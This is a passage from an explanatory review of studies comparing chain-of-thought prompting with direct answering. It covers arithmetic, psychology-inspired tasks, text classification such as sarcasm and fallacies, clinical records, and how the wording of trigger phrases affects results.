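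The equals sign is of limited use as a practical test because it may appear only in the model's reasoning, which the user would have to generate before checking for it. For questions without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when CoT would help, so someone who labels posts has no rule for picking out the ones that would benefit.

### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves planning what to calculate and then executing the calculation. Suppose Courtney counts 48 people at an event, and Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. A chain of thought normally contains both steps, so a gain in accuracy could come from either.

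Sprague and colleagues separated the two with few-shot prompts on mathematics and logic problems. As well as ordinary direct answering and CoT, they had the model write a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical statements for logic. The model then either gave the answer immediately after the plan or worked through the plan step by step. In a final version, an external program ran the plan instead. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

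| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (deduction) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then step-by-step solution | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary CoT | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then external program | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and ContextHub and FOLIO are logic tests.

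On GSM8K, having a plan raised accuracy by only 3 points over direct answering. When the model also worked through the plan, accuracy rose by another 52 points. So the model could usually set up the problem, but it couldn't get the answer without writing the intermediate results. This is also evidence that length alone doesn't explain the gain, since the plan added text before the answer but hardly helped by itself.

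The results with the external program support the same explanation. It did no better than the model's own working on small numbers, but scored about 20 points higher than CoT on large ones because Python doesn't make mistakes in multiplication. Sprague and colleagues call CoT "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs.

The claim that CoT mainly helps with execution is well supported for arithmetic but only partly for logic. On FOLIO, all five methods scored within five points of each other, and the external program couldn't run 16.7% of the plans. On ContextHub's deduction problems, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.0% to 55.8% with a plan but no working, and to 73.0% with ordinary CoT, so most of the gain came with the plan.

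More steps also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of being right and the model never corrects an error, the whole chain is right only 36% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, then falls as errors build up. The paper itself attributes such failures to limited attention capacity and recommends handing long computations to external tools.

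### Tasks where thinking also harms people

Most of the losses that Sprague and colleagues found were small. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used psychology to look for large ones. People do worse on some tasks when they reason in words. Liu and colleagues predicted that language models would also do worse if the cause was something models share with people, such as the limits of language, but not if it was specific to people, such as a small working memory. They chose three tasks of each kind.

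One task was learning an artificial grammar, an arbitrary set of rules for stringing letters together. People who have seen strings from such a grammar can often recognise new ones without being able to explain how. Some studies find that they do worse when told to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each test string, they showed a model 15 examples from one grammar and asked whether the new string belonged to it. Half of the 4,400 test strings did and the other half had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%.

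| Model | Direct answering | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Three smaller or older Llama models also did significantly worse with CoT, by about two points each. The paper's abstract reports a larger drop of 36.3 points between GPT-4o answering directly and the reasoning model o1-preview. GPT-4o's 23-point drop with CoT is better evidence, because the abstract's figure compares two different models and uses a subset of 440 strings on which GPT-4o scored 94.0%, well above its result on the full set.

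In the second task, face recognition, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five others, all of whom fitted the same verbal description. CoT lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6%. All six models did worse, though one model's drop could easily be due to chance. Words like "brown hair" can't separate faces that all have brown hair, so describing the faces doesn't help and may distract the model.

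The third task is the most relevant to classification. The model had to learn which of two labels applied to each of ten vehicles. It went through the list up to 15 times and received feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique colour, so the model could remember the label for each colour. All earlier answers stayed in the prompt.

GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get every label right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4 passes, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With CoT, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight out of ten vehicles labelled correctly, which is what the 80% rule would give. It seems to have kept returning to the general rule in its reasoning even though it had been given the correct answers. Labelling guidelines that contain arbitrary exceptions could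 cause a similar problem, although Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

### Where the comparison with people failed

Liu and colleagues expected no harm from CoT on the other three tasks, and they were mostly right. In one, people become worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other after explaining how both could be true. GPT-4o was barely above chance on this task when it answered directly, so it had little accuracy to lose. With CoT, its accuracy on one set of statements rose from 53.2% to 93.9%. But the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had done best on that set when answering directly, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.

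Another task showed two cups of different shapes and asked how much water one needed for both to spill at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Models presumably have no such physical experience to draw on. CoT did not significantly change the performance of any of the five models tested.

The last task was to choose the best of four apartments from long lists of good and bad features. People who deliberate over such lists can choose badly, perhaps because they can't remember everything. A model has the whole list in its prompt and can add up the points. When one apartment was clearly the best, CoT raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 43% to 20%, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after its reasoning.

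In the 2024 abstract, Liu and colleagues wrote that CoT maintains or improves performance on these three tasks. In the 2025 conference version, they called the effects mixed, with some negative changes, which fits the numbers better. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever hurts people's performance on them.

A conference poster by Liu and colleagues compares their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague's tests. CoT hurt performance significantly more often on Liu's tasks, and by larger amounts. Human psychology therefore seems a useful guide to where CoT might fail. The comparison doesn't show how common such failures are, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected to find them.

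Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and language models a new word-analogy task. Interference from words with similar meanings hurt the performance of both and led people to work through the analogy in sequence.

### Hidden rules and pattern recognition since 2025

Learning a grammar from examples is a form of induction, which means inferring a general rule from particular instances. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested induction in language models with chess, poker, dice games and blackjack. They mixed ordinary rules with invented ones, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally. They gave the models only records of play and asked them to state the rules. GPT-4o checked each answer against the real rule.

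Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the invented chess rules, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The experiment can't show that reasoning caused this gap, because the two groups contain different models, some of very different sizes. The DeepSeek reasoning model, for instance, was a 32-billion-parameter version.

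Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of how reasoning could go wrong. They represent the model's current belief as a point, and e is its distance and direction from the truth. Each step of reasoning changes the error as follows:

new e = (1 − γα) × old e + γ × noise

Here γ is how far the model moves its belief at each step, and α is how well the step addresses the real question. If γ is 0.5 and α is 1, each step halves the old error and adds some noise. If α is negative because the model is following an irrelevant idea, each step increases the error.

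They conclude that the expected error falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length. This requires a further assumption, that the quality of the steps changes along the way. If γ, α and the amount of noise are the same at every step, the expected squared error either keeps falling or keeps rising. The quality may well change when a model keeps reasoning after it has found the answer, but that doesn't follow from the equation.

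Some newer models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch their extended reasoning on or off. *SyntaxBench* (2026) made this comparison on tasks about individual characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. When the prompt included one example, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off. Gemma4-31B performed almost the same either way on four tasks that it had nearly mastered.

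Which tasks benefit from CoT depends partly on what a model can do without it. The earlier results might suggest a gain on character tasks, because they are symbolic, but a model can't gain much on a task that it already does in one pass. In 2022, text-davinci-002 had room to improve because it almost never managed to join the last letters of four names without writing out steps.

Other recent studies find that reasoning lowers performance on particular kinds of judgement. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones on six benchmarks, and the reasoning models did better on four. They did worse on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper classes as mainly pattern recognition. Sprague's survey would have put this dataset under logic, where CoT usually helps, so a task's label is an imperfect guide to whether CoT will help.

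In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, where the literal reading is often wrong. It hurt on some physics questions and trick questions about wording, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. Deciding whether a post is sarcastic might resemble the questions about a speaker's meaning, so reasoning may help with some judgements about language.

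*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning went along with more wrong answers. The length probably did some of the harm, because limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, but models may simply reason longer about hard questions. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification. They did better when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to an option.

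There is also evidence that such losses are uncommon. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using questions meant to reveal overthinking. It found little evidence that reasoning significantly lowered accuracy for most types of answer, though it made users wait longer. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of reasoning, because training the Qwen3 models to reason may have made their direct answers worse. With reasoning off, they did worse on numerical questions than older Qwen2.5 models of similar or smaller size.

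## Accuracy when the answer is a class label

A model usually has few intermediate results to write down when it classifies a text. In the survey by Sprague and colleagues, classification was among the many tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference on average. But large gains and losses can average out to near zero, and more recent tests on classification have found both.

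### Understanding the text and knowing the labels

To classify a text, a model has to understand it and know where the people who designed the labels drew the boundaries. Some boundaries are conventions that nobody could work out from the text alone. In TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type of answer, the correct label for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" is "human". A careful reader might well choose "description", since the question asks for a description of Lincoln. In AG News, which sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology, a story about a broadcaster giving free airtime to Republican committees in California counts as "world".

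Models can do very badly when they don't know the labelling convention, and an instruction to think step by step doesn't supply it. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested language models on sorting attacks by type, with no examples in the prompt. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.95, about the same as smaller models trained on labelled data, because words like "explosion" identify the category. On the category "unknown", the language models scored between 0.03 and 0.09. The trained models scored 0.61 and 0.65 because they had learned from examples when human coders use that label.

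Reasoning could still help a model understand the text. Guo and colleagues cite the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers", which a model labelled non-ironic when it answered directly but correctly labelled ironic with a chain of thought. In another example, a reviewer praises a film for being less preachy than similar religious films. The model's direct answer was "negative", perhaps because most of the striking words are negative, but it answered correctly after reasoning. Reasoning might also help when a label has several criteria. If the guidelines define a hateful post as an attack on people for belonging to a protected group, a model can check separately whether the post attacks anyone, whom it attacks and why.

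Reasoning can also cause errors in two obvious ways. A model can read too much into a plain text, or it can drift from the official definition of a label towards its own idea of the word's meaning. Drift may explain the Lincoln question, where a model chose "human" when it answered directly but "description" with a chain of thought, which is sensible but wrong in TREC. Guo and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each kind of change happens.

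### Nine models on five datasets

Guo and colleagues tested nine models between December 2025 and February 2026. They used five datasets: AG News, TREC, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative), a set of 784 tweets labelled for irony, and iSarcasmEval (1,400 tweets labelled for sarcasm). Their prompt listed the label names without defining them and asked for exactly one. The chain-of-thought version added "Let's think step by step." They ran each combination five times at a temperature of 0.9 and averaged the results. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage, first for direct answering and then for CoT.

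| Model | News topics | Question types | Sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 → 86.7 | 92.6 → 92.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 85.9 → 86.0 | 75.0 → 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.3 → 84.7 | 85.8 → 86.1 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 79.3 → 74.8 | 67.0 → 64.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 → 88.6 | 88.4 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 94.6 | 79.0 → 77.1 | 61.9 → 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 84.8 → 86.9 | 88.2 → 88.7 | 94.7 → 93.7 | 71.6 → 70.8 | 56.4 → 57.2 |
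| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 | 83.6 → 86.9 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 71.5 → 76.4 | 53.7 → 60.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.8 → 86.7 | 85.4 → 84.0 | 92.8 → 93.3 | 66.7 → 65.9 | 51.7 → 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 → 81.5 | 82.9 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.9 | 70.2 → 62.0 | 62.1 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 → 83.9 | 81.8 → 76.0 | 92.9 → 90.6 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 32.0 → 53.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74.3 → 77.9 | 67.4 → 61.5 | 91.0 → 91.1 | 40.4 → 60.1 | 28.6 → 47.3 |

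Out of 45 comparisons, CoT raised the score by more than a point in 13, lowered it by more than a point in 12, and changed it by a point or less in the other 20. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, barely changed on any dataset.

In their abstract, Guo and colleagues describe the gains from CoT, and from voting over several chains, as "consistent but limited", typically 1% to 3% on the larger models. This overstates the gain from a single chain of thought, which averages about half a point across the five larger models (the top five rows). All of that gain comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the other four models lost 0.3 points on average.

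The losses on question types look large partly because they are measured in macro-F1. Llama-3.1-8B's macro-F1 fell by 11.4 points, but its accuracy fell by only 5.8, from 82.2% to 76.4%. Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 fell by 5.9 points and its accuracy by 1.2. With only 500 questions across six types, a few mistakes on a rare type can move macro-F1 by several points. Gemini-2.5-Flash's loss on irony is more reliable, because it corresponds to about 36 of the 784 tweets and the five runs differed by much less than that.

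CoT also used more tokens. For GPT-5.2, the average number of tokens per run rose from 81,667 to 170,244, while the average macro-F1 went from 87.3 to 87.1. For Qwen3-8B, tokens rose from 71,938 to 123,828 and macro-F1 rose from 65.8 to 73.9. The increase in tokens can be much larger for a model whose direct answers are very short. On news topics, CoT used about 14 times as many tokens as direct answering for Kimi-K2 and 21 times as many for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.6 times as many for Gemini-2.5-Flash. These ratios are calculated from the macro-F1 per token that Guo and colleagues report for each dataset.

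The low figure for Gemini suggests a problem with the comparison. Its direct answers on film reviews used about 375 tokens per sentence, even though the label is a single word. Gemini was probably reasoning before it answered in both conditions, so its loss on irony may come from adding a second round of reasoning.

### Do subjective tasks gain more?

Guo and colleagues call news topics and question types objective tasks, and sentiment, irony and sarcasm subjective ones. They conclude that reasoning helps more with subjective tasks because it can bring out implied meanings. The average changes in macro-F1 seem to support this, but mostly because of two models.

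| Dataset | Average change, all nine models | Without Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Question types | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Sentiment | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Irony | +3.4 | −1.6 |
| Sarcasm | +4.1 | −0.4 |

Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of the irony and sarcasm labels right when they answered directly, which is worse than random guessing. CoT mostly corrected this. With these two models excluded, irony shows the largest average loss of any dataset, and the only average gain is on news topics, which are supposed to be objective. Sentiment doesn't support the claim either, because it is a subjective task and CoT made no difference, though every model already scored above 90 and had little room to improve.

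Only one of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3.2, fits the claim, with its largest gains on irony and sarcasm, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

Dividing these tasks into subjective and objective may also be a mistake. In iSarcasmEval, the people who wrote the tweets labeled them for sarcasm, so a model has to infer what the writer meant, and sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. Question types are supposedly objective, but the Lincoln example shows how much they depend on convention. Asking whether a model's mistakes come from misinterpreting the text or from unfamiliarity with the labels might be more useful.

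In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B four solved examples and still asked for direct answers. Its score on news topics rose from 78.3 to 86.0, higher than the 83.9 it reached with CoT and no examples. On sarcasm, its score rose from 32.0 to 42.3, well short of the 53.0 it reached with CoT. We'd expect these results if examples mainly teach conventions and reasoning mainly helps with understanding. But on question types, the examples lowered the score for direct answers by 3.5 points, which doesn't fit this pattern.

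### Better judgement or a change in how often a label is used

With CoT, Gemma-3-4B's score on sarcasm rose from 28.6 to 47.3, which looks like one of the method's best results, but the model may not have become better at recognising sarcasm. The test set contains 200 sarcastic tweets and 1,200 others, a split that Guo and colleagues don't report. These counts, together with the published accuracy and macro-F1, are enough to estimate how many tweets of each kind each model labelled correctly, assuming that every answer was one of the two labels.

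| Model and prompt | Sarcastic tweets found (of 200) | Other tweets wrongly flagged (of 1,200) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, direct | 200 | 1,000 | 28.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CoT | 189 | 687 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 97 | 212 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoT | 192 | 606 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 179 | 556 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, CoT | 188 | 451 | 60.6 |

When it answered directly, Gemma labelled about 1,200 of the 1,400 tweets sarcastic. With CoT, it labelled about 324 fewer tweets sarcastic, and only 11 of those 324 were sarcastic. Dropping the label from 324 tweets at random would have removed it from about 54 sarcastic ones, so CoT did more than make Gemma use the label less often. But Gemma could have got this result by applying the label more strictly, without getting any better at recognising sarcasm. The improved score is also unimpressive, because a classifier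 that labelled every tweet non-sarcastic would score 46.2.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite change. Its macro-F1 fell by ten points even though it found almost twice as many of the sarcastic tweets, because it also wrongly flagged nearly three times as many non-sarcastic tweets. Its average recall across the two classes rose from 65% to 73%. The drop in macro-F1 therefore comes from labeling too many tweets as sarcastic and doesn't show that the model got worse at telling the two kinds of tweet apart.

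Which prompt is better for Llama depends on the purpose. CoT might suit someone who wants to catch as much sarcasm as possible and will check every flagged tweet. Direct answers are better for estimating how common sarcasm is. The true share is 14%, and the estimate would be 22% from the model's direct labels and 57% from its CoT labels.

With CoT, DeepSeek-V3.2 found more of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged fewer of the ordinary ones. This is the clearest sign in the table that reasoning improved a model's judgement, although the model still wrongly flagged more than a third of the ordinary tweets. All three models found at least 94% of the sarcastic tweets with CoT, but they also labelled a great many ordinary tweets as sarcastic.

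### Fallacies, emotions and news stories

Classifying fallacies, which are arguments with faulty reasoning, requires the model to analyse an argument, so it may suit CoT better. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, on seven datasets with between 5 and 23 types of fallacy. They ranked several prompting methods by macro-F1 in each test and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

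| Prompt | Average rank | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the text, analyse it for fallacies, then classify | 4.13 | 12.3% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 4.33 | 6.0% |
| Direct answer, with definitions of the labels | 4.65 | 4.1% |
| Direct answer, without definitions | 4.90 | 5.0% |
| Check whether the premises support the conclusion, then classify | 5.84 | 12.5% |

Zero-shot CoT ranked slightly ahead of both kinds of direct answer, but ranks don't show the size of the gains. On a set of propaganda from news articles, GPT-4 scored 35.4 with CoT and 34.8 with the direct prompt that had no definitions.

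The results also depended on the subject. On political debates, news articles and posts about COVID-19, the smaller models ranked best with CoT, while the GPT models did better when the prompt simply defined each label. Pan and colleagues note that these datasets can define fallacies slightly differently from usual. A strong model could apply a definition given in the prompt, so providing one is probably more useful than asking the model to reason without it.

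The prompt about premises and conclusions did worst of all, and it shows how reasoning can lead away from choosing a label. The prompt follows a formal definition of a fallacy, in which the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Because this is true of every fallacy, checking for it doesn't distinguish one type from another, yet the models' reasoning focused on that check instead of on identifying the type. Models named a type outside the list or denied that there was a fallacy about three times as often with this prompt as when they were given definitions and asked for a direct answer.

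A more recent test gave uniformly positive results. *GTA* (2025) introduces a method for training classifiers, and first compares the Qwen3-4B model with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| SST-5, sentiment in five grades | 45.9% | 50.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| Emotion | 51.2% | 58.0% |
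| BBC News, topics | 80.4% | 90.0% |

The largest gain was on news topics, which is further evidence against the idea that subjective tasks benefit most. The results come from switching on reasoning the model had learned in training, so they don't show that a trigger phrase would have the same effect. They also cover only one small model, and Qwen3 models may answer unusually badly with reasoning off, as *OptimalThinkingBench* suggested for numerical questions.

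### Clinical records

The largest comparison of CoT and direct answering on specialised text was also one of the least favourable to CoT. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. They told the models either to answer without any explanation (direct) or to give a detailed step-by-step analysis before the result (CoT).

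CoT lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models, and weaker models generally lost a larger share of their score. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. The effect went in the same direction when Wu and colleagues tried four more pairs of prompts on four of the models.

Many of the tasks aren't classification, so this doesn't show that CoT is bad for clinical classification. The average combines accuracy for tasks with labels, F1 for information extraction, and word overlap with a reference text for summaries and answers to questions. The tasks come from a benchmark that largely the same team describes in *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). *BRIDGE* shows the effect of CoT on each type of task in a chart, but gives numerical scores by type only for the direct prompt.

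A related comparison is possible because the printed scores include Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on. The table lists each model's score with reasoning off, then on.

| Model | Classification | Similarity of two texts | Finding medical terms | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.3 → 65.7 | 42.6 → 36.5 | 26.1 → 35.6 | 17.3 → 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7 → 67.4 | 46.0 → 39.9 | 26.1 → 38.6 | 17.9 → 15.8 |
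| Qwen3-14B | 63.8 → 67.9 | 44.4 → 40.7 | 31.3 → 39.4 | 17.2 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.5 → 67.9 | 44.6 → 40.2 | 36.2 → 40.8 | 17.8 → 15.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.8 → 68.4 | 46.9 → 37.9 | 36.6 → 42.5 | 16.5 → 15.1 |

Reasoning improved classification in all of these models, by 1.6 to 7.4 points, and also helped them find medical terms. It made them worse at judging how similar two texts were, although that task also has a fixed set of labels. This is probably because the boundaries between grades of similarity are largely a convention, so reasoning can lead a model to the wrong grade. The small losses on question answering are harder to interpret, because scoring by word overlap penalises correct answers that are worded differently.

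As with *GTA*, these gains come from trained reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 33.9 across all 87 tasks with its reasoning mode off. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this slightly to 33.3, while switching on its reasoning mode raised it to 40.0.

Solved examples helped much more than CoT prompts. Five randomly chosen examples improved the scores of 91 of the 95 models, and Gemini-1.5-Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. Examples show a model both the required format and the conventions of the task, so we can't tell from this result which of the two the models lacked.

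### Longer reasoning and larger losses

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the loss was larger when the reasoning was longer. For each of four models and each task, they sorted the cases by the number of words the model wrote, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared CoT with direct answering on the cases in each group. For GPT-4o, the loss grew from roughly 5% in the groups with short reasoning to 15% in the groups with long reasoning. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

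Models write more about harder cases, and the direct answers were also somewhat worse on the cases with long reasoning. But the direct scores fell much less than the CoT scores, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. The length may not have caused the mistakes, however, because a model may write more when it has misinterpreted a record. *BRIDGE* reports the opposite pattern across models, with those that wrote more doing better on English classification. The models that wrote the most were recent reasoning models, which may have been better classifiers for other reasons.

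Wu and colleagues also used software to pick out the medical concepts in each record and in the models' reasoning. The losses were smaller when the reasoning covered more of the concepts in the record. The reasoning in wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. Models may handle this shorthand badly, though it may also be more common in difficult records.

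The team used OpenAI's o3 model to check the reasoning for mistakes on three tasks, one about predicting deaths and two about diagnosis. It checked for hallucination (claims that the record or medical knowledge doesn't support), omission (leaving out important facts) and incompleteness (reasoning that breaks off or doesn't justify the answer).

| Error found in the reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | MeLLaMA-70B |
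|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incompleteness | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert who reviewed a random sample of 200 agreed with at least 97% of the errors that o3 had flagged. This agreement rate gives little information about how many errors o3 missed. One mistake the expert noticed was treating a patient's past condition as current. This could plausibly lead to a wrong diagnosis, and a model that reasons at length about the patient's history has more chances to make this mistake.

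However, the models that made more of these errors didn't always lose more from CoT. GPT-4o had by far the fewest hallucinations, but its average score fell by 8.0% with CoT, compared with 6.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. The two measures needn't agree, because the losses cover all 87 tasks and the error check only three, but the errors found don't explain why CoT lowered the scores.

### How much of the loss could be unusable output?

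Some of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than poor clinical judgement, because a model that writes a long analysis has more opportunities to end in the wrong format. When an answer was unusable, *BRIDGE* replaced it with a random label on classification tasks and treated it as empty on extraction and free-text tasks.

GPT-4o's direct answers were right 69% of the time on the classification tasks. If 10% of its answers on a two-label task became unusable and were replaced with random labels, half of the replacements would be right and accuracy would fall by about 2 points. On finding medical terms, where GPT-4o scored 45, the same failure rate would lower its score by about 4.5 points. Averaged over all the tasks, an extra 8% of unusable answers would be enough to produce GPT-4o's whole loss if each one scored nothing.

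This calculation shows only what could have happened. In the error check, the three general-purpose models almost never left their reasoning incomplete, which is some evidence against it. But a complete analysis can still end with an answer that the program can't read. Wu and colleagues limited their analysis of medical concepts to models that gave usable answers more than 90% of the time with CoT, and a model could meet that threshold and still lose several points to formatting.

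*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) separates unreadable answers from wrong ones by reporting the share of answers that the program can't read, then recalculating macro-F1 using only the readable ones. If CoT still does worse on the readable answers, formatting can't be the whole explanation. The second score can be misleading, because unreadable answers may be concentrated in certain classes. If a model tends to ramble on its hardest cases, leaving them out will make it look better than it is.

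## How much depends on the wording of the instruction

Most comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering use one wording for each. If other wordings would have changed the scores by several points, a small gain or loss might come from the wording rather than the method.

### Sixteen phrases on one arithmetic test

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 trigger phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Nine encouraged the model to reason, four discouraged reasoning or misled the model, and three were irrelevant to the question. The table shows 12 of them.

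| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | Encouraging | 78.7% |
| "First," | Encouraging | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | Encouraging | 74.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | Encouraging | 72.2% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | Encouraging | 70.3% |
| "Let's think" | Encouraging | 57.5% |
| "Before we dive into the answer," | Encouraging | 55.7% |
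| "The answer is after the proof." | Encouraging | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Misleading | 18.8% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | Misleading | 9.3% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | Irrelevant | 13.1% |
| No phrase (direct answering) | | 17.7% |

Every encouraging phrase beat direct answering by at least 28 points. None of the other seven phrases beat direct answering by more than about one point, and six of them scored between 13% and 19%. Reynolds and McDonell had proposed the table's fourth phrase in 2021.

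"First," did almost as well as the best phrase, though it doesn't mention thinking. It comes from work on robots, where a model turns a general instruction into a list of actions. A model that has to continue from "First," will probably write a first step and then a second. "Let's think" mentions thinking but not steps, and it scored about 20 points lower. So a phrase seems to help to the extent that it gets the model to write out steps.

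This explanation may not apply to one of the misleading phrases, "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer", which scored 18.7%. The model may have reasoned correctly and then given a wrong answer because it was following the instruction.

The order at the top of the table is uncertain because the best phrase led "First," by only about eight of MultiArith's 600 questions. It led "Let's think" by about 127, which is far too many to explain by chance.

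The test covers only one model and one dataset, MultiArith, where the trigger phrase produced one of its largest gains in the 2022 results. The choice of phrase could therefore affect accuracy more there than on most other datasets. On CommonsenseQA, where reasoning lowered accuracy, the phrase that elicits the most steps might be the worst choice.

### Searching for phrases automatically

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically. Later that year, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It starts from a set of questions Q with known answers A, and looks for the instruction ρ with the highest average score:

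ρ* = the ρ that maximises the average of f(ρ, Q, A)

In the simplest version, the score f is 1 if the model gives the right answer when it follows the instruction ρ, and 0 if it doesn't. Another version uses the log probability that the model assigns to the right answer. This version can distinguish between two poor instructions even if neither ever produces a right answer.

APE first shows a language model a few questions with their answers and asks what instruction could have produced those answers. It scores each proposed instruction on a small random sample of questions, drops those that score poorly, and tests the rest on more questions, so most of the computation goes to promising instructions. It can also ask the model for new instructions that resemble the best ones in meaning, but Zhou and colleagues found that these extra rounds rarely improved on the best instruction it already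 had.

Instructions written by Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) matched or outperformed human-written ones on 24 language tasks. For chain-of-thought prompting, APE produced "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..."

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made more use of the scores. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), uses one model to write instructions and another to test them. The first model's prompt lists earlier instructions with their accuracy, from worst to best, so the model can pick up on what the successful ones have in common. The prompt also includes a few sample problems and asks for a better instruction. The first model writes up to eight per round, the second tries each on training questions, and the results go into the list for the next round. The search stops when scores no longer improve or after a fixed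 number of rounds.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when Google's PaLM 2-L answered the questions. Long phrases are cut short.

| Source of the phrase | Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO, written by a PaLM 2-L tuned to follow instructions | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |
| OPRO, written by PaLM 2-L | "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| OPRO, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo | "A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach…" | 78.5% |
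| OPRO, written by GPT-4 | "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking…" | 74.5% |
| Kojima and colleagues | "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| APE | "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | 58.8% |
| None | | 34.0% |

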